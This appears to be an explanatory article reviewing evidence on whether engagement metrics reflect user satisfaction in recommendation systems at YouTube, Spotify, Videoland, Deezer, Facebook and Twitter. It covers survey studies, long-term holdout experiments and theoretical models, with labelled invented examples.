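Fans can also make a divisive channel look well liked. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told Bergen and Shaw in 2019 that the five most recent videos from Red Ice TV, which critics accused of promoting white supremacy, had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Organized groups can flood a video with dislikes and negative survey answers.

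YouTube handles false videos with a separate system that can override engagement and survey answers. Human evaluators judge whether videos are inaccurate, misleading or potentially harmful, with help from medical doctors and other experts on specialized subjects. YouTube trains models to apply these judgments across the site, demoting borderline videos and promoting authoritative sources on news. After the demotions began in 2019, US watch time from recommendations of borderline videos on channels viewers didn't subscribe to fell by 70%, though some of the lost viewing probably came from people who would have given those videos five stars.

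### YouTube's stated goals in 2026

In early 2026, YouTube's help page for creators listed two goals for the recommendation system: to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction." Watch time was not one of them, whereas the goal in 2011 was "Watch time, and only watch time."

But YouTube doesn't define long-term satisfaction on the page. It lists survey responses as one signal among many, including likes, shares, comments and how much of a video people watch. On its page for viewers, YouTube says surveys help it understand "satisfaction, not just watch time," but that homepage recommendations rely mainly on watch history. Someone who has never answered a survey still gets a full homepage of recommendations, while someone who has turned off watch history and has little past viewing on record gets none there. YouTube doesn't say on either page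 how much watch time it would give up for a higher rating.

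## 2018 to 2026: Spotify tests listening behavior against satisfaction surveys

Google's researchers had found that people gave very different ratings to items they had completed to a similar extent. Researchers at the music service Spotify found that the same behavior can be a good or a bad sign depending on what the person came to do, which is one likely reason for the difference in ratings.

Satisfaction is even harder to infer from engagement with music. Over 70% of listening time on Spotify passes while the app isn't on the screen, according to *An Audio-centric Multi-task Learning Framework for Streaming Ads Targeting on Spotify* (2025). Someone who plays a playlist for three hours may love it or may have left the room. *Beyond User Needs* (2020), a study of 12 Spotify listeners in Boston, points out that runners and drivers can't easily press anything, whatever they think of the song.

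### Looking for new music

In 2018, Garcia-Gathright, St. Thomas and colleagues studied a system that helps people find music they don't know (*Understanding and Evaluating User Satisfaction with Music Discovery*). They interviewed users, ran a survey, and built a statistical model that estimates satisfaction from behavior on the platform. According to Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke (*Intent-Satisfaction Modeling*, 2023), 4.6% of the people emailed the survey responded.

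People behaved differently depending on whether they wanted to listen to the recommended songs right away or use them as a starting point for exploring. If someone puts on a playlist while cooking, a skip probably means they disliked the song enough to interrupt what they were doing. Someone looking for new songs may skip 28 out of 30 in ten minutes, save the other two, and be delighted.

Garcia-Gathright and colleagues found that a user's goal, how far they departed from their usual behavior, and their peak interactions with individual tracks were informative about satisfaction.

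Measuring departures from habit adds information that a simple total leaves out. Suppose two people each save three songs from a playlist. One saves three songs from every playlist, and the other hadn't saved anything for months. The saves are a much better sign of satisfaction from the second person. Comparing people with their own past also removes some of the differences in temperament that make comparisons across users so misleading.

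Peak interactions matter because a discovery playlist needs only one or two great finds. A listener who plays all 30 songs once, for 100 minutes in total, may not remember any of them. Another listener gives up on 29 songs within seconds but plays the remaining one six times and saves it. The second listener spends less than half an hour listening but is probably happier with the playlist.

### Eight reasons for using the home page

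*User Intents and Satisfaction with Slate Recommendations* (Lalmas and Mehrotra, 2021) describes a much larger study of Spotify's home page, which shows rows of playlists, artists and other suggestions. Lalmas and Mehrotra had published the study with colleagues in 2019.

The researchers interviewed 12 users in person about why they used the home page, then sampled 3 million American iPhone users for an in-app survey, which had a 4.5% response rate. They used the interviews, the survey and a clustering method to identify eight intents. Seven were to reach saved music quickly, find new music to play now, match a mood or activity, find something in particular, put on background music, save music for later, and explore an artist in depth. The eighth was for people who were on the home page only because it was the first screen they saw.

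The data contained 200,000 judgments about intent and satisfaction from 116,000 users, linked to what they did in the app. However, the survey appeared only when someone returned to the home page from another page. A person who opened Spotify, started a saved playlist and put the phone away never saw it, so the survey probably missed many sessions in which people quickly found what they wanted.

The researchers then compared three ways of predicting satisfaction from behavior.

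| Model | How it used intent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global | One model for all sessions, with intent as an extra input | Not much better than random |
| Per-intent | A separate model for each intent | Much better than the global model |
| Multi-level | One model that treats intents as related groups | Over 20% more accurate than the global model |

The multi-level model also beat seven of the eight per-intent models, by 4% to 14%. Its advantage is that it can use information from other intents when one has few survey answers. Removing intent from the global model made it perform even worse.

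The most useful signals of satisfaction also depended on what listeners wanted. Dwell time and how long people took to succeed were the most informative for those who wanted their saved music quickly, but neither helped for background listening. For people exploring artists, saving and downloading tracks mattered more.

### How opposite effects cancel out

An informative behavior can look useless when its meaning depends on what the user wants. In an invented example, a music app records 200 sessions on its home page, half by people who want a playlist they have already saved and half by people who want something new. A short session usually means that someone in the first group found the playlist at once, or that someone in the second group gave up.

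| | Satisfied after a short session | Satisfied after a long session | Correlation between length and satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a saved playlist | 60 of 70 | 9 of 30 | −0.55 |
| Wants new music | 6 of 30 | 56 of 70 | +0.57 |
| All sessions | 66 of 100 | 65 of 100 | −0.01 |

An analyst who saw only the last row would conclude that session length is unrelated to satisfaction. The analyst's best guess would be that everyone is satisfied, which is right for 131 of the 200 sessions. A separate rule for each intent would be right for 161.

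Adding intent as an input doesn't necessarily fix this. A simple model then raises or lowers its estimate by a fixed amount for each intent, but it still applies the same session-length effect to everyone. In the example, that effect would be close to zero, and the model would still predict that everyone is satisfied. This may be why Spotify's global model did so badly even with intent included.

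The mix of intents also determines whether a company raises or lowers overall satisfaction when it optimizes for session length. Suppose the app makes its home page more absorbing, so that short sessions become long ones, and satisfaction changes as the table suggests. The share of satisfied users rises by 60 percentage points among people who want new music and falls by 56 among people who want a saved playlist. If 80% of visitors want a saved playlist and the rest want new music, overall satisfaction falls by about 33 points. If those proportions are reversed, it rises by about 37. Each type of user behaves the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the mix.

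The early studies of reading time had already found that the meaning of a long visit depends on the reader's task. Spotify's study is much stronger evidence because of its size, but as in the earlier studies, the researchers didn't change the ranking to see whether satisfaction changed too.

A company also has to know what each user intends, and it can't ask everyone. Bénédict and colleagues cite a study at Pinterest in which a simple model could predict intent quickly during a session. If the model guesses wrong, though, the company could count a failure as a success.

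### A weaker result for video

Bénédict and colleagues repeated the Spotify study on Videoland, a Dutch video service with a little over a million users. Between November 2021 and January 2022, they asked visitors to the home page why they were using it and how happy they were with it on a scale of five smiley faces. About 3% responded, giving 2,632 complete answers.

Knowing users' intent helped much less than it had at Spotify. Logistic regression was 81% accurate at predicting who would give one of the top two ratings, whether or not it included intent, because it labeled practically everyone satisfied.

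Intent helped the model somewhat in identifying users who gave the lowest rating. Accuracy rose from 87% to 92%, and the share of its lowest-rating predictions that were correct rose from 16% to 28%. But the model identified only 20% of these users, down from 26%. Judging by these figures, about 6% of users gave the lowest rating, so a model that never predicted it would have been about 94% accurate.

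The difference may be due to the small sample, or to the survey appearing after only seven seconds on the home page, before most people could have watched anything. The multi-level model on Videoland may also have contributed, because it let intent change the general level of satisfaction but not the effect of each behavior. It therefore couldn't have detected a reversal like the one in the invented example. Separate models for each intent could have, but some were trained on only a few hundred sessions.

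Spotify's result may also have been inflated. Few of the surveyed users were dissatisfied, so the researchers balanced the data by generating artificial examples of the rarer answers. If they did this before setting aside sessions for testing, near-copies of the test sessions could have ended up in the training data. They reported no margins of error.

Videoland's survey may have changed behavior as well. People bookmarked an average of 0.03 titles per session overall, but those who reached the question about intent bookmarked 0.09. Two of that question's possible answers mentioned the watchlist. Either people who use the watchlist are more willing to answer surveys, or some respondents discovered it by reading the question.

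Users also explored differently on the two services. Videoland users who wanted something new watched trailers and clicked around, whereas Spotify users exploring an artist mostly played songs for longer. A behavior that indicates successful exploration on one service may therefore be a poor indicator of it on another.

### Podcasts that people return to

Spotify's later work relies more on long-term behavior than on surveys. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a podcast recommender that looks 60 days ahead. The old system picked the show that a user was most likely to try. The new one also estimates on how many later days they will come back to it:

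score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected return days)

For example, if a user has a 10% chance of trying show A and would return on one day, A scores 0.10 × (1 + 1) = 0.20. If the same user has a 6% chance of trying show B but would return on five days, B scores 0.06 × (1 + 5) = 0.36 and ranks first.

The researchers tested this on a banner that recommended one unfamiliar show to each user. For 37% of users, all the methods in the test chose the same show. Among the rest, fewer people tried the recommended show under the new system than under the old one. But over 60 days, users under the new system spent 81% more minutes on the recommended show and listened to it on 32% more days. Optimizing for the first listen had evidently led Spotify to recommend shows that people tried and then dropped.

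The 81% applies only to the recommended show, so some of that time may have replaced other listening. A second test changed a whole row of recommendations for nine weeks. By the eighth week, users' total podcast listening was 1.7% higher, and 5.4% more users had found a show that they played on at least three days and for at least two hours. The gains took weeks to build, so a short test would have underestimated them.

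Coming back to a show for two months is a better sign of satisfaction than clicking on it once. Maystre and colleagues call their goal long-term satisfaction, but they measured only podcast listening, and neither test included a survey. They also didn't track subscriptions, so they didn't measure retention in Netflix's sense, and their theory assumes that recommendations don't affect whether someone leaves Spotify.

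Counting return days also favors shows that publish often. A daily news show releases a new episode every morning, while a monthly show releases about two in 60 days, so its listeners have fewer reasons to return unless they play old episodes. The daily show can score higher even if people like the monthly one far more, much as watch time favors long videos.

*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) avoids waiting 60 days for each result by predicting it from the data collected so far, as Netflix does with missing feedback. This worked better than waiting for the full result or optimizing a short-term proxy.

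### Varied listening and retention

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) used actual retention to test whether people with varied tastes stay longer. The study represented each song as a vector, a list of 40 numbers, so that songs that often share a playlist point in similar directions. A listener's score is the average similarity between the songs they play and the average of those songs' vectors, so a low score means varied listening. Someone who plays only one song scores 1, and someone who splits their time evenly between two songs at right angles scores about 0.71.

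The researchers scored how varied the taste of tens of millions of paying subscribers was in July 2018 and checked who was still active a year later. Among the least active subscribers, those with the narrowest taste left at a rate 30 percentage points above the average for all subscribers, compared with 5 points above for those with the most varied taste. Among highly active subscribers, the rate was 3 points above the average for those with the narrowest taste and 7 points below it for those with the most varied.

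These differences are large and remain after controlling for how many songs people played. But as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, varied listening and staying on Spotify may both be signs of someone who loves music. The comparison is between different users, so it doesn't show that recommending more varied music would keep anyone subscribed.

People's listening was less varied when an algorithm or editor chose the songs than when they chose for themselves. If variety does increase retention, recommendations could increase listening in the short term but lose Spotify subscribers later. Listening may also have been less varied because people turn to recommendations when they want more of the same.

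The researchers also ran a one-week experiment on 540,000 users of Spotify's free version. They treated songs streamed as a proxy for satisfaction and songs skipped as a proxy for dissatisfaction. Ranking songs by similarity to the user's taste, instead of by popularity, had these effects:

| Listeners | Songs streamed | Songs skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Varied taste | +10.0% | +4.7% |
| Narrow taste | +25.7% | +2.9% |

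If streams measure satisfaction and skips measure dissatisfaction, both increased. Skips rose less than streams, so the new ranking was probably better, particularly for people with narrow taste. But Spotify limits how many songs free users can skip per hour. Someone who dislikes most of a playlist can run out of skips, and the songs they then sit through may count in the playlist's favor. A survey of even a small share of these users would have helped to settle whether the new ranking was better.

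### "Satisfaction" at Deezer

*Familiarizing with Music* (2025), from Spotify's French competitor Deezer, combines survey answers with streaming data. The survey asked how interested people were in unfamiliar music, so their answers are stated preferences and don't show whether they enjoyed what they found.

*Music Playlist Captioning at Scale with Large Language Models* (2026) reports an 11.5% increase in "satisfaction" from an A/B test on millions of Deezer users in September and October 2025. Deezer added written descriptions to its personalized playlists without changing how it recommended them. It counted users as satisfied if they saved tracks, or listened for a long time and skipped little.

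The share of users who tried a recommended playlist rose by 24.9%, more than twice as much as "satisfaction." If Deezer calculated both as shares of all users in the test, then among people who tried a playlist, the proportion it counted as satisfied fell by about 11%. As with thumbs-up per play at Netflix, that could happen without anyone having a worse experience, but Deezer would have to ask its users to know whether anyone did.

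## 2018 to 2024: Facebook's experiments with engagement and user surveys

Unlike Deezer, Facebook surveyed its users. It said in *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) that it would rank a viral post lower if enough people told it they would rather see other posts. Zhang and Chen (2016) reported in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* that by February 2016 Facebook was asking tens of thousands of people a day to rate how much they had wanted to see posts, from one to five stars.

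Most of the publicly known results come from a leak. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues explain in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* that Frances Haugen, a former member of Facebook's civic integrity team, shared more than 1,300 internal documents in 2021, which reached Congress and hundreds of journalists. Cunningham and colleagues later used many of them as public evidence for what 18 participants had said at their workshop. The workshop was off the record, so people who weren't there can't check findings attributed to "one platform."

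Haugen's job focused on harm, so the documents she leaked probably contain more negative findings than a random sample of Facebook's research would. Many of the public figures also lack margins of error.

### Meaningful social interactions

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company quickly came up with a plan that December to rank posts by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions," or MSI. When Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the change in January 2018, he presented it as a sacrifice, saying people would spend less time on Facebook but that time would be more valuable.

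A second reason was that Facebook feared people who had stopped interacting would eventually stop visiting, according to internal documents reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021).

The company measured its success in points. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30. Multipliers adjusted these values depending on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. The points didn't depend on whether a conversation was pleasant. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments earned the same number of points as 480,000 likes, before multipliers.

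In tests that August, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly rose.

Reported satisfaction hardly changed. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 2018 test that withheld the new ranking from some users, the change increased the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. Later measurements with large samples found barely significant or no significant effects on satisfaction with the News Feed, its relevance, and whether it showed people who were important to the user. The last result is the most disappointing because the change was meant to show people more of their friends and family.

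Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users about their feeds in the summer of 2018, and that many users felt the quality had gone down.

Both findings can be true if the feed got worse for everyone, including the holdout. Suppose 30% of users gave the top rating in January. Publishers then learn to post angrier material, which lowers the share by 2 points in both groups, while the new ranking adds 0.15 points for users who have it. By summer, 28% of the holdout and 28.15% of everyone else give the top rating. The test shows an improvement of about 0.5%, although both groups are less satisfied than in January.

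Some evidence suggests that publishers responded this way. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told Facebook that staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform." One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. But the summer surveys can't show how much of the perceived decline came from the new ranking, because many other things happened to Facebook and its users in 2018.

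### Why overall satisfaction barely moves

A ranking change usually alters a small part of what people see, and the feed is only part of what they consider when asked whether they like Facebook. Suppose a change replaces one post in 20 with a post that users rate one point higher on a five-point scale. The average rating then rises by 0.05 points. If a one-point improvement in the feed raises satisfaction with Facebook as a whole by 0.2 points, this change raises it by 0.01 points. With a typical standard deviation of one point between users, that is an effect of 0.01 standard deviations, which takes about 157,000 answers per group to detect reliably.

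The 0.5% result was probably near this limit too. If 30% of users normally give the top rating, a 0.5% increase raises the share to 30.15%, and a test would need about 1.5 million answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even if the leaked figure meant half a percentage point, the test would need about 130,000 answers per group. One of Facebook's 2018 surveys about the MSI change covered 100,000 people in total.

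An average can also hide a large effect on a small group. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them and no change for the rest. Several platforms at the workshop said they often saw large differences in effects by country, age or how heavily people used the product, though others thought most changes affected everyone about equally.

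Facebook staff wrote in 2020 that such measures were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions." Questions about specific experiences work better because ranking changes often shift the answers. For example, Meta, Facebook's parent company since 2021, ran a survey asking whether people had come across things like bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days. If a platform demotes nudity, fewer people will report seeing it, but that doesn't show whether they enjoyed the rest of the feed.

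### A feed with almost no ranking

Engagement tracked users' apparent wishes most closely when Facebook made its largest change. In February 2018, a researcher almost entirely turned off the ranking for 0.05% of users. Engagement fell significantly, and people hid 50% more posts, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021). Hiding a post is a fairly clear sign that a user disliked seeing it, though it isn't a survey answer.

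Techdirt concluded that people spent more time on the worse feed. Cunningham, however, reports that a nearly chronological feed had reduced time spent by 3% after ten days in a 2018 test, which may have been the same experiment. The drop was still growing when the analysis appeared.

*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", in which an employee called the evidence in favor of ranking "extensive, and nearly universal." People preferred ranked feeds to chronological ones. But the employee also described a harm that an ordinary A/B test would miss. Good ranking hides posts from friends users have little in common with, so accepting a friend request has almost no downside. People end up with hundreds of "friends" and become less willing to post anything personal. Colleagues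 disagreed in the comments, and the argument is speculative. If it is right, ranking slowly removes the posts that people joined Facebook to see, and a test would miss the loss because it affects the test and control groups alike.

### Posts that people engage with and object to

In November 2018, Zuckerberg wrote in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* that the closer a post comes to breaking the rules, the more engagement it tends to get, even from people who later say they disliked it. This pattern can reverse the correlation between engagement and reported satisfaction, because a system that selects for engagement will keep finding posts that come close to breaking the rules. Internal research similarly concluded that, for posts in general, engagement "doesn't necessarily mean that a user actually wants to see more of something," according to a document quoted by CBS News.

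Facebook also asked people whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world." In 2020 it found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, were more likely than average to be rated "bad for the world."

This is weaker evidence against engagement than it appears. The question doesn't measure satisfaction, because a person can enjoy a savage joke about a politician and still think the world would be better without it. A viral post also reaches many people who don't follow its author, so its ratings could fall even if its original readers loved it.

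The wording of a survey question also affects the results. According to workshop participants, "Do you like this post?" often gets quite different answers. Former employees have said that Facebook chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham describes this practice as common and thinks platforms want to demote certain posts without appearing to judge them, which a survey allows by letting them say that users asked for it. In 2020, News Feed engineers were told to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and refer only to user preferences. If a company tries several questions and keeps the one whose answers differ from engagement on the posts it wants to demote, that difference is partly a result of the company's choice.

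Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that a Facebook team used the answers to train a model to predict which posts people would call bad for the world, then demoted those posts. Objectionable posts became less visible, and the team wrote that "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," meaning people opened Facebook less often. In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in the feed, but sessions and time spent held steady, and Facebook approved this version.

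Facebook had introduced MSI to make time on the site more valuable, but it had become a similar constraint on changes with the same aim. In April 2020 staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

### Two years with fewer quality terms

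Facebook's ranking score also included quality terms, which lowered the scores of posts with features such as misleading headlines. The company removed many of these terms for a random group of users, called the "minimal integrity holdout." The largest effect came from removing the penalties on clickbait and on links to ad farms, which are sites that exist mainly to show ads.

After one month, people in the holdout were more active by most measures, including seeing about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues take the two-year result from *Broken Code*, a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Horwitz had to rely on other sources because Facebook answered questions about its recommendation system in 2019 with "Absolutely not," according to Harvard Magazine's *Facebook's Failures* (2024).

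In *The Unbearably High Cost of Cutting Trust & Safety Corners*, Motyl and Ellingson (2024) add that many users without the protections disengaged or quit, while those with the strongest protections became more engaged over time. They give no figures.

A small increase in quitting can produce such a reversal. Suppose that without quality terms, the users who stay see 0.45% more posts, but an extra 0.05% of users leave each month.

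| Time since the change | Extra users lost | Posts seen by the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.05% | +0.40% |
| 6 months | 0.30% | +0.15% |
| 9 months | 0.45% | 0 |
| 12 months | 0.60% | −0.15% |
| 24 months | 1.2% | −0.75% |

The departures are easy to overlook in the first month, when only one extra user in 2,000 leaves. An analyst who compared only the people still using Facebook would never see the reversal, because that group is up 0.45% throughout. To see it, the analyst would need to include the people who left and count zero posts for each of them.

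The results of YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos also looked bad at first and good later, but the change took months. Moehring and colleagues want rules requiring platforms to run holdouts for at least 12 months, publish combined results and submit to independent audits. In the invented example, a six-month holdout would still be too short to reach the right answer, but 12 months would be enough.

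Even a two-year experiment may understate the harm of removing the quality terms. The terms still applied to nearly everyone else, so publishers had little to gain from clickbait while the experiment ran. If Facebook had removed the terms for all its users, publishers would have produced far more clickbait.

Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for over four years and helped write up the workshop, said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that it is hard to persuade a team to accept something that hurts its current metrics by promising benefits in two years.

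The holdout measured activity, and nobody has published what its members said in surveys. People who leave because of clickbait are presumably dissatisfied with it, so the result suggests that short-term engagement was a poor guide to satisfaction in this case. That may not be true of every kind of bad post. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality posts, which disappoint people after they click, from sensitive ones, such as hyper-partisan politics or nudity. Demoting low-quality posts tends to increase retention, but demoting sensitive ones often reduces it. The results for the "bad for the world" model might therefore not have improved even after two years.

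### Predicting survey answers

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used models that predict users' survey answers about individual items. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both are normally distributed, a model this accurate will pick the higher-rated of two random posts about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

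A correlation of 0.2 is poor for judging a single post but still useful for ranking thousands of them. The model may also be somewhat more accurate than 0.2 suggests, because people don't answer consistently. If the same person's answers on two occasions would correlate at only 0.5, random inconsistency alone could reduce a correlation of 0.28 with their underlying opinion to 0.2. Several platforms found that a model's accuracy varied by subject, for instance between cats and politics, so they might need to collect more answers on the subjects where it did badly.

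"Worth your time" was one of Facebook's main survey questions. In a 15-day test in 2020, the company included predicted answers to it when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

This is surprising because, in Cunningham's experience, people often rate misinformation as "worth my time." More generally, answers to most such questions correlate highly with engagement and often negatively with objective measures of quality. In the workshop paper, written a year later, Cunningham and co-authors instead say that item-level answers typically correlate positively with quality. The difference may be partly because platforms keep the questions whose answers correlate positively with quality.

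The 12% result could occur even if people didn't recognize misinformation. A false post might be in the top 1% for predicted comments but only the top 20% for "worth your time." Giving the survey weight in the ranking would move that post down, even though most readers still consider it worthwhile. The published result covers what people saw, but not whether they found the new selection more worthwhile.

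### When a survey adds something to engagement

Multiple platforms said that at least one of their survey-prediction models correlated with long-term retention. Other models didn't, depending on how the survey question was worded and whether the company defined retention by views or by visits. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this correlation. Cunningham had earlier written that a Facebook prompt asking people whether they would like to see more posts like the one shown "apparently" increased both retention and many measures of quality.

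A correlation with retention isn't enough to make a survey useful, because engagement may already contain the same information. Cunningham gives a formula for combining two signals. Applied to engagement and predicted survey answers, with everything in SD and normally distributed, the best weight for the survey is:

weight = (s − c × e) / (1 − c²)

Here s is the correlation between the survey and a post's effect on retention, e is the correlation between engagement and that effect, and c is the correlation between the survey and engagement. If s is 0.25, e is 0.30 and c is 0.5, the survey gets a weight of 0.13, and engagement gets 0.23 by the same formula with s and e swapped. If c is 0.83 instead, the survey's weight falls to about zero. So a survey can correlate well with retention and still be of no use to a company trying to increase it, if the survey mostly duplicates the information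 in clicks and comments.

Cunningham thinks predicted preferences generally do add something. The company can't look up these correlations directly because it never observes one post's effect on whether someone is still using Facebook next year, so it has to infer that effect from experiments.

### A model of dislikes

Facebook also tried learning from the small X in the corner of each post, which removes the post from the user's feed. People use the X more than most other controls because it is on every post, but negative reactions are still rare. One Facebook analysis found about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones.

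The company trained a model on this "lightweight negative feedback" to predict whether someone would dislike a post, then used its predictions in the ranking. Compared with a control group, the results were:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| "Worth your time" | +3.3% |
| "Helps to understand political issues" | +3.9% |
| "Leads to useful political discussions" | +4.3% |
| Prevalence of viral inflammatory content | −8% to −10% |

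Cunningham and colleagues date the analysis to 2022, but that is probably when it became public, since they cite it from the leaked papers.

This is some of the best evidence from Facebook that a ranking change can improve reported satisfaction. The first three rows are survey answers, and Facebook trained the model on a different signal, so the gains don't just reflect a model trained to predict those answers. They are also much larger than the 0.5% gain from the MSI change, though the measures aren't directly comparable. Here people rated individual posts, and the dislike model also acts on individual posts. Cunningham and colleagues don't report the effect on engagement, so it is unclear how much, if any, Facebook gave up.

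People can also use negative feedback to suppress posts they don't want others to see. Some platforms limit how much any one signal counts, and others have considered scoring each user's trustworthiness. A random survey is harder to manipulate this way because users can't choose when it appears.

### Political posts after 2020

Facebook moved furthest from engagement in ranking political posts. In 2021 it stopped ranking these posts higher when it predicted that people would comment on or share them. Two other platforms at the workshop had also changed how they ranked political and health posts. In April 2023 Meta said it was giving more weight to survey results for political content.

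In January 2025 Meta changed direction and said it would treat political posts from people and Pages that users follow "more like any other content," ranking them by signals such as likes and views, in an announcement quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*. Meta said these signals help it predict "what's meaningful to people," which is close to how it had described comments and reshares in 2018.

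## 2022 to 2026: independent tests of engagement ranking against what users say they want

When Meta went back to ranking political posts by signals such as likes and views, it assumed that people mostly engage with posts they value. Researchers outside the companies have examined that assumption with a mathematical model, surveys about individual posts, and experiments that changed people's feeds.

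### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved the chips and want more, or may hope that someone takes the bowl away.

In their model, a user with two selves sees one item after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically moves on to the next one. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, knowing that it may not be able to leave when it wants to. The model has four quantities:

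- Value (v) is the average benefit of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- Span (q) is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- Moreishness (p) is the chance that an item draws the impulsive self on to the next one.
- The outside option (W) is what the user would gain by spending the same time on something else.

The reflective self stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. The user then continues for another p/(1 − p) items on average, losing W on each. Therefore:

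session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user stays away. The table shows some invented cases with W = 1.

| Content | v | q | p | Items per session | Net value per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Interesting for longer, but less valuable | 1.2 | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 3 |
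| More moreish | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more moreish | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the first three changes lengthens the average session from 10 items to 14, but only one benefits the user. If a platform keeps making its content harder to stop consuming, engagement will rise steadily until the user suddenly quits.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most valuable in only two ways. It can be more moreish, or it can have a longer span and a lower value, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. They also prove that maximizing engagement works well if no content is very moreish and all items have about the same value.

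Moreishness isn't always bad, because the items that are hardest to resist may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that, from the same starting point, value rises from 1.5 to 1.95 as moreishness rises from 0 to 0.9. Net value then rises from 5 to about 6.5 at a moreishness of 0.55, before falling to 0.5 at 0.9. Sessions lengthen from 10 items to 11 at 0.55 and 19 at 0.9.

The model is purely theoretical. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, which some people would dispute.

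### What surveys add to session length

Kleinberg and colleagues show that a platform can learn what kind of content it has by asking people at the end of a session how satisfied they were and comparing their answers with session length. If span is greater than moreishness, the longest sessions are mostly ones in which the reflective self stayed interested, so beyond some length, longer sessions are better. If moreishness is greater, longer sessions are eventually worse.

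In an invented example, two apps have the same value (v = 3) and outside option (W = 1), but app A has a span of 0.9 and a moreishness of 0.8, while app B has a span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 0.9. Session lengths have the same distribution on both apps, averaging 14 items, so their logs look identical. However, the average net value of a session is 16 on app A and 1 on app B.

| Items in the session | Average net value, app A | Average net value, app B |
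|---|---|---|
| 5 | +4.7 | +3.3 |
| 10 | +9.3 | +3.7 |
| 20 | +22.3 | +0.7 |
| 30 | +38.7 | −5.7 |

Even a modest number of survey answers could distinguish the two apps, especially if the platform compared sessions by the same person, so that differences in temperament didn't distort the result.

A platform could also ask people how much time they want to spend and compare their answers with the time they actually spend. On app B, people want 5 items on average and consume 14. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimizing this gap, since someone who never opens the app has no gap.

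### Twitter users rate their own feeds

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed without showing them to the person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, as in Twitter's chronological feed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

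For each tweet, they answered yes, no or indifferent to whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. This question measures stated preference, not enjoyment. They also described the tweet author's emotions and their own, and said whether the tweet was about a political or social issue. The table shows the differences between the engagement-ranked and chronological tweets, in standard deviations.

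| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Both differences in the last row are statistically significant (p = 0.022 and p = 0.005) but small. If answers are scored 1, 0 and −1 and have a standard deviation of about 0.8, the overall gain equals one tweet in 20 moving up a step, for example from "indifferent" to "yes." The loss for political tweets equals about one in seven moving down a step.

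The small overall gain probably came from nonpolitical tweets. If a fifth of the tweets in each feed were political, the rest would need an average gain of about 0.12 standard deviations to produce the overall gain of 0.06.

Twitter had found in A/B tests that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed than with the chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also found that the engagement-ranked feed increased engagement in a seven-week experiment in 2023. Engagement ranking therefore raised both engagement and stated preference overall, but it selected political tweets that people wanted less.

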